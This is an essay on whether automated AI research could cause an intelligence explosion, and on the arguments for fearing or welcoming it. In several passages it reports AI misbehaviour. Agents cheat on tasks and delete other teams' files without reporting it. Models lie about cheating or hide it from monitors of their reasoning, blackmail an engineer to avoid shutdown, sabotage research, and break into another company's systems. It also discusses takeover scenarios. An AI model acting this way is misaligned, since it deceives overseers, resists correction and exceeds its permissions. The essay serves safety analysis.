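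If the number of automated researchers grows a hundredfold but the number of chips stays the same, the new researchers may have nothing to run their experiments on. Whether that stops progress depends on how far they can replace experiments with thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that software alone can produce such an explosion only if researchers' labour can substitute for computing power easily enough. They tried to measure how easily it can from how AI companies responded as the relative prices of labour and computing power changed.

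Their results conflict. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, labour substitutes for chips fairly well and an explosion remains possible. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, research needs both labour and chips, and a shortage of chips prevents the explosion. Better algorithms don't remove this obstacle by themselves. An algorithm that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a model that is effectively twice as large, so the experiment has to double in size to match.

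Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, which favours the optimistic assumption. But some of the best ideas help little until a model is large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10% on the final training of its models. OpenAI evidently needs those experiments, at least while it relies on human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the attempt to measure substitution inconclusive.

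A shortage of chips might also be temporary. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two slower feedback loops. In the first, AI designs better chips as well as better software, and in the second it also helps to produce the chips. Either loop could drive an intelligence explosion even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone.

Tasks that resist automation can also limit progress. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on how fast people improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely, because AI is better at some parts of training than others. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware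 research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

Ord's paper on the mathematics of intelligence explosions focuses on what he calls the generation time, which is how long one round of the improvement loop takes. The usual equations leave this time out because they treat improvement as continuous. With it included, a true mathematical singularity, in which capability grows without limit in a finite time, is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Halving it every round is quick enough, but cutting it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length is not. If the generation time is fixed, no improvement per round is large enough to produce a singularity.

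In the 29-month example, capability would have to double in less than a month by the ninth doubling, but a long training run now takes three months. Companies can partly get around this limit by improving a model they have already trained, and one new model might bring several doublings at once. Ord therefore still thinks growth could be faster than exponential for a time. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time stopped shrinking, and finally level off.

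### Whether the loop is strong enough now

So far the calculations have assumed full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop sustains itself today, when people still do much of the work. By "self-sustaining" they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or chips. In their model, this happens if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

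They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second term therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as the median answer in its survey of researchers suggested, each of the 16 points raised their productivity by about 9%. The loop would then be a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

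That 9% is an average, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones, so the loop may be nearing the threshold. But the fourfold gain is probably too high, and research inputs may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If it takes that much more input to get the same progress, the return to research is below 1 and each point has to contribute more than 15%.

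*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. The speed of progress won't settle whether it will run away, because a company with a large budget can advance quickly while its number is below 1, and another can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

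Burtsev also shows that several companies together can pass a threshold that none of them passes alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from its rival's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The number for the pair is then 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, but a regulator who tested each company separately would miss this.

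### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad made one of the fullest cases against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI would accelerate until it far surpassed human intelligence, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He thought this was an extraordinary claim and that its defenders had not produced strong enough evidence for it.

His objections overlap with the four frictions. Ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall because one essential component is hard to improve, however much the others improve. Physical limits and scarce resources eventually stop any rapid growth. And extra computing power seems to bring diminishing gains in intelligence, since exponential growth in computing has brought only roughly linear gains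 at tasks such as chess.

A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, puts the point about chess mathematically. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it reaches only about T log T, which is barely better than linear growth. The writer found it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind. If so, a machine could keep improving itself without the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow.

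Chess is a weaker example than it looks. Ord points out that the usual chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. If a program gains 100 rating points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. We can't learn anything about an explosion from chess results without knowing which scale matters for research, which the results don't show.

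The figures for chips don't settle the question either. Chipmakers had to recruit 18 times as many people, whereas an automated laboratory gains researchers as its software improves. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, so long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, which is what r above 1 means. Thorstad's point about essential components is harder to answer, because Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation and no direct evidence about slow processes.

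Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, has a more basic objection. She argues that because nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build something smarter than us, it is purely speculative that machines will soon do it. Her colleague Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that her standard would rule out forecasting almost any new technology, since anyone who could specify an invention completely would be well on the way to having made it. He is right about that, but his reply gives no reason to expect such machines soon.

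Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, has made the best-known recent case for doubt. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". The economist Noah Smith published the piece on his blog and later, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), summarised its argument in four points: AI can automate only short pieces of research; each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power; and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

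Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but they found the loop too weak by less than a factor of two. The result depends heavily on how much one trusts people's estimates of their own productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. In METR's broader survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If AI researchers had gained only 1.4 times, each point would be worth about 2%, and the loop would be roughly seven times too weak. The same model can therefore support either conclusion, depending on the size of the productivity gain, which nobody has measured reliably.

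Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating looked weaker less than six weeks later, when METR reported its findings on Anthropic. His point about cost has held up better. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress required more research spending. They think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. One reply is that companies still have to pay human researchers, and automation would make this labour much cheaper. But it wouldn't make chips cheaper to the same extent, so the answer again depends on whether labour can substitute for chips.

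According to Smith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving famous open problems within a few years. Patel thinks AI research also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields, and that machines can likewise practise it thousands of times and check their answers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, though he accepts that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

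The comparison fits much of the daily work of AI research, such as making code run faster, but it fits the largest decisions less well. A computer can often check a proof quickly, but a company may have to spend months and a great deal of money to find out whether a training method works on the biggest models. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents, for example, the winning method did not transfer cleanly to larger models. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

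### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about automated research. Twenty of them named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

The researchers disagreed about how it would happen. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

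The two groups also explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said that they had watched objection after objection turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one student said that anyone who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot. Others noted that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. Company staff know more about the newest systems, but they also have more incentive to be optimistic about them.

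The 25 participants are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already took the subject seriously were therefore more likely to be asked and perhaps more likely to accept. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions on several questions. The interviews took place before most of the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

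Other forecasts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which experts and forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, and an AI system could become able to build its successor without growth in effective computing power tripling in speed.

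### How much the ethical question depends on the answer

In 16 of Field's 25 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 placed automated research among the gravest risks, so at least 11 did both. These researchers evidently thought it dangerous for reasons that don't depend on runaway progress.

Some concerns do depend on r. If a year's progress took five weeks, governments and safety researchers would have weeks for work that now takes them years, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals might become impossible to catch. The benefits could also arrive sooner. Someone confident that r will stay below 1 has less reason to fear such a sudden change or to hope for its benefits.

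Progress can be dangerously fast without accelerating forever. In Ord's example, automation makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again, but the world still gets a decade of progress every year.

Other concerns would remain even at today's pace. People who hand over research may lose the ability to check it, and a slower handover would only give them more time to notice. A model with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors however long each one took to build. Companies could keep their most capable research models to themselves, and 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to do this more often. The public has a claim to a say in whether machines replace human researchers, whatever the value of r.

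The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. The evidence that companies are handing more research to machines is much stronger than the evidence about where this leads or how soon. Smith, who is undecided about an explosion, thinks AI will look godlike by 2040 whether or not one happens.

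The fears and the hopes also require different kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in narrow skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than in skills of broad practical use. These narrow skills may be enough for machines to take over much of AI research, but curing diseases also takes laboratory work and clinical trials, which faster software can't speed up nearly as much. An explosion confined to narrow skills could therefore weaken human control over AI well before it delivered most of the promised benefits.

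If a self-sustaining loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, people who wait for clear proof may decide too late. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, because these figures would improve estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what companies spend to run AI researchers, although the companies must know.

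## The case for fear: machines that design their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to ban the building of superintelligence. Lawfare quotes the central prediction of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. The prediction applies even to careful companies. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, though one would leave less time to prevent the outcome.

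### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Their argument has three main premises:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. A system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, would get its way against them, and they would not survive the result.
3. If the first such system has the wrong goals, people will not get a second attempt.

These premises support a weaker claim than the book's title. If training went wrong in half of all cases, they would imply roughly an even chance of extinction, which is appalling but not a certainty. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) makes the milder claim that loss of control is the "default outcome". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but argues that they also rely on two unstated premises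 and that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

The gap matters less for deciding whether to build such machines than for judging the book, because even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would be a very strong reason not to build them.

### Training and goals

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up billions of numbers and a procedure that keeps adjusting them towards outputs that score well, rather than writing goals into the model. Developers can see the outputs, but nobody can yet reliably work out a model's goals from its numbers. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims for high scores may behave identically in training, and differ only when the most helpful action is not the one that would score highest.

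The book's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. The taste for sweetness reliably led people to energy-rich food only in the environment where it evolved.

But developers can find a bad habit in a model and retrain it, and natural selection has no equivalent step. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks the evidence its title calls for. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. They are still right that an analogy can't show how often training fails. Tests on existing models can measure this, at least for systems much weaker than the ones the book is about.

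Many of these tests look for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task properly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

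Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

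The spread shows that present methods don't have to produce models that cheat often, which is encouraging. But the book is about what happens if *anyone* builds a superintelligence, so the worst developer matters more than the best. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks also doesn't show what a model would do if it were much more capable and had more to gain.

A high rate of cheating is easier to interpret. It is worth taking seriously because, as the headline of Cawley (2026) puts it, "A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems." InternetUA mentions supporting research from Anthropic, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Models may also lie about cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested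 five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### An accident at Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

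During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved while it was getting worse. If the number of cheats rose by the same 26% as those features, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

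This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any product. In a comparable run without the fault, mentions of cheating stayed about level, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can therefore avoid this particular mistake.

The written reasoning of AI models may become less informative, and this may be unavoidable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly because of this possibility, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is trying to inspect what happens inside the models directly.

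### How far good behaviour carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment depends on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which some models, faced with fictional dilemmas, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models.

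Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. These worked about as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Stories about AIs that behaved admirably helped too, although they had nothing to do with blackmail.

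This is evidence against the idea that training only ever teaches a model to pass its tests. But a company could still fool itself, because in the same experiments, training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour on those tests without reducing it on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

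Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' earlier finding that some methods carried over, since Lindsey was describing what often happens. Developers can sometimes get the result they want, but they cannot reliably predict how far it will extend.

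The evidence supports the premise that training is unreliable, but it does not show that training nearly always fails, which Yudkowsky and Soares would need to support the claim in their title. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still "very worried" about later ones. Both opinions are reasonable, because nobody has tested these methods on a system that people could not correct.

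### Would a more capable system win?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, although they can't say how. Similarly, someone who plays chess against a leading program can predict the loss without predicting a single move. Almost any goal, they argue, is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and when no one can switch the system off. People would die because the system took what they needed to live, not because it hated them, much as animals die when builders clear a forest.

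Chess is a favourable example, since both sides start with equal forces and neither can switch the other off. People would own the data centre where a new AI system started, run the factories and power stations it depended on, and perhaps have other AI systems on their side. These advantages are worth less if companies give AI wide access to the world because it is most useful there, or if they fail to contain it. In July 2026, as Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI agents undergoing security tests went beyond their intended limits and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

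A system with different goals from ours also would not necessarily kill everyone. If it cared about people even slightly, it could spare them with little effect on its other aims. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that caring slightly, in a way people would welcome, is itself a specific goal that training would have to produce. That seems right, but a weak concern for people is presumably easier to produce than a complete set of human values, and current models learn from a great deal of human writing about what people value.

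The premise is therefore most convincing for a system that greatly exceeds people in every relevant skill and is free to act, and less so for one that is superhuman at coding but mediocre at running a power grid. Chan and colleagues place human extinction at the far end of a range of possible catastrophes from loss of control.

### One attempt or many

Engineers can't repair a space probe once it is far from Earth, so it has to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is similar because its methods have to work on the first AI system that can resist correction, even though developers will have tried them only on systems that couldn't.

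In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares. His plan starts by getting an AI to follow instructions where failure would be harmless, and then tries to make that behaviour hold on "dangerous inputs", his term for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. Developers can't learn by trial and error in those situations, because an error could be catastrophic.

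The blackmail tests are a small example of the difficulty. Anthropic's earlier alignment training consisted mostly of conversations, which was good enough for models that mostly talked but left gaps once models began to use software tools. But the tests are also evidence against the premise, because Anthropic found the gaps in a fictional setting, investigated the cause and changed its methods before the models could do much harm.

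People have therefore already had many attempts with weaker systems. They will get more if capability rises in small steps and each model closely resembles the last. The premise is about the step from systems that people can correct to systems they cannot. The larger that step is, the less people can rely on what they learned from weaker systems.

### What handing over the research adds

When human researchers build each model, a flaw in one does not automatically reach the next, because people choose new training data, compare results and sometimes discard a model. If AI does this work, a model's flaws can affect how it builds its successor. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones. Even without intending harm, a system might prefer training examples that resemble its own behaviour or give high marks to answers that share its faults. A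 system could also interfere deliberately. In tests, Anthropic has found models that covertly sabotaged AI research they objected to.

AI already influences the values of later models. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude wrote advice conversations for training, reviewed them and rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting. The influence was good in this case, and people had designed the procedure and measured the outcome, but the result shows how much a new model's character can depend on the judgement of the model that prepared its training data.

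Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults. A researcher who has debugged a hundred training runs may sense that something is wrong with the next one, but someone who has only read an AI's summaries has little to compare it with. The loss could be hard to reverse, because young researchers learn by doing the routine work that companies hand over to AI first.

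Anthropic similarly warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control.

Small risks add up over many generations, as a simple calculation shows. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers are only an example. Suppose each generation has probability *p* of keeping the intended values if the one before it had them, and a failure is permanent. If *p* is the same every time and does not depend on what happened earlier, the chance that *n* generations in a row keep those values is *pⁿ*. The first two rows of the table use this rule, and the others change one assumption.

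| Assumption | Chance that twenty generations keep the intended values |
|---|---|
| Each generation succeeds with probability 0.99 | about 0.82 |
| Each generation succeeds with probability 0.95 | about 0.36 |
| As above (0.95), but people catch and repair half of the failures | about 0.60 |
| The chance of failure is 1% in the first generation, 2% in the second, and so on up to 20% | about 0.10 |
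| A single method has a 5% chance of being flawed, and otherwise works every time | 0.95 |

A 1% risk that would look acceptable for a single model becomes an 18% risk over twenty generations. But this calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent of the others, which would not be true in practice.

If every generation uses the same training method, the method may be sound or flawed for all of them. Almost all the danger then comes at the start, so treating each generation's risk as independent overstates the total. That assumption understates the total if each generation is harder to check than the one before, as in the row where the risk climbs to 20%. With only a few test results from early generations, people could not tell these cases apart.

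The simple rule also leaves out the repair of failures. In the example, catching half of them raises the chance of success from 0.36 to 0.60, so even imperfect human oversight is very valuable. Automating the research puts this benefit at risk. Values can also drift gradually, so that each model seems close enough to its predecessor while the twentieth is far from the first.

Companies might use AI reviewers to replace the lost human ones, but it also matters whether the AI reviewers' errors are independent. If five reviewers each miss a flaw one time in five, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases, whereas five copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it one time in five.

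Reviewers and researchers may also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen no earlier work. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. The tests used short tasks and showed tricks spreading between agents, which is different from goals spreading. Still, a company that runs thousands of agents in one shared project can't assume that a fault in one agent won't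 spread to others.

No company has yet developed a full generation of AI without people. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and said that people remain involved even where AI has taken over parts of the work.

### Outpaced societies and unchecked power

Some of the gravest fears would remain even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI progress accelerated sharply, dangers could arrive faster than society could prepare for them. They single out dangers that spread by themselves but whose remedies require physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to patients one at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital,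 so defenders have a better chance of keeping up, although organisations may still be slow to install security patches.

The order of advances also matters. A model that can help design a pathogen is more dangerous if it appears before reliable safeguards against misuse. Faster progress gives people less time to improve that order or to decide not to develop a capability at all.

Chan and colleagues also fear that automated research could weaken the checks on those who hold power. Anyone who wants to rule by force has always needed many soldiers, police and officials, and has had to consider that some of them might refuse, leak or resign. If AI can do their work, a small group needs far less cooperation. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first. People with secret access to the best models could use them to manipulate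 important decision-makers.

Companies depend on cooperation too. Today a company that wanted to do something plainly wrong on a large scale would need thousands of employees to go along with it. Anthropic suggests that a firm of 100 people might come to do the work of one with 10,000 or even 100,000, and it mentions surveillance of whole populations and influence campaigns tailored to each person among the harmful uses of such productivity. Most of Field's interviewees expected secrecy about the best research models to grow. That secrecy would make such projects harder for outsiders to notice.

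Better alignment does not remove this fear, and aligning a machine to obey its owner makes it worse, because a perfectly obedient machine is a better tool for a coup than one that sometimes refuses. A machine that refuses on moral grounds is safer in that respect, but people then depend on its moral judgement being good, which brings back the doubts about training. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring the AI systems they use to follow the law. This would help against an unlawful seizure of power, but less against a government that can change the law.

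They also give several reasons why the worst might not happen. AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general. Rivals may catch up quickly enough that nobody keeps a decisive lead, and some new capabilities may favour defence. However, while rivals catching up quickly protects the balance of power and so reduces the fear of a dictator, it also increases the fear of terrorism by putting dangerous capabilities into more hands.

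### Letting AI solve alignment

The most hopeful reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that automation also speeds up safety research. If current models are aligned well enough, they could find better safety methods before much stronger systems arrive. Anthropic considers this possible, and adds that such models might be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't find those methods.

There is good evidence for part of this reply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a smaller model. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on tests the agents had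 not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

This result is stronger than that of Anthropic's April experiment. But Chen and colleagues chose faults for which researchers already had benchmarks. They cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may misjudge the work and miss its errors. The risk of losing control depends heavily on such tasks, which include finding information that a model contains but leaves out of its answers, and supervising a system more capable than its supervisor.

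The reply resembles Good's hope of learning control from the machine itself, but it is not completely circular, because people can safely use an untrusted system where they can check its answers. Better tools may widen the range of answers they can check. It is an open question whether that range will grow faster than the systems' ability to deceive, and the accident at Google shows that a familiar check can seem to improve while it is failing.

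### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind most of these fears. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can invent something in a month, but hospitals, courts and factories have to change their habits, train staff and satisfy regulators before the invention makes much difference. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise the work around them.

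Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that an AI system, however capable, gets power only if people give it some. Organisations have strong reasons not to entrust important decisions to a system that has failed at less important ones. A catastrophe would therefore require many institutions to ignore a long series of warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor favour building many separate protections to help society withstand failures over relying on making one superintelligent system safe.

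Anthropic accepts that even with full recursive self-improvement, the slowest steps would still set the pace of change for most people, because more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. This is a good reason to doubt that better software would transform everyday life within months. It also makes a sudden takeover harder to imagine, since a machine would face the same physical delays.

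The view that institutions will set the pace is less convincing inside the companies that build AI. They can use a new model for research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a hospital or regulator to adopt anything. Anthropic loosened its supervision of Claude's work considerably during 2026, while its models were still failing some tests of honesty and good behaviour. Competition gives a company a reason to trust its models early, and people outside the company may suffer if that trust is misplaced. Institutions can set the pace of AI research only if someone has the authority and information to slow it down, and so far the companies hold most of both.

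## The case for welcome: faster cures and the cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, uses the daily figure to argue that doing without it is dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". If automated research could prevent many of these deaths, delaying it would let people die who could have been saved, and anyone who wants to slow the research has to take those deaths into account.

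### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100.

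Amodei thinks that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of them are new tools for measuring or altering living things. One example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that researchers adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Amodei concludes that biology is short of people who can connect what is already known, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The AI he has in mind would choose the experiments and direct laboratory robots or human staff, as a senior scientist directs students, rather than only analyse data.

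Amodei accepts that there are limits to how much AI could speed up research. Cells take time to grow, experiments on animals take months, and those on people often take years. Some data do not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year, and he rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would solve everything within days. His forecast requires extremely capable AI but not runaway AI progress.

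He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150. He admits he has no rigorous method behind this list, and the trends he cites are weaker support than they seem. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. Another century at that pace would reduce them by 87%, and a reduction of 95% would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy did nearly double in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, so it is weak evidence that anyone can slow ageing. Drugs that already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% are better evidence.

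Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. He writes that he had mostly avoided talking about the benefits because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they do. His five to ten years begin only when the "country of geniuses" exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of their half-day research tasks in October 2026, so it is doubtful that this period has begun.

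### Altman's gentle version

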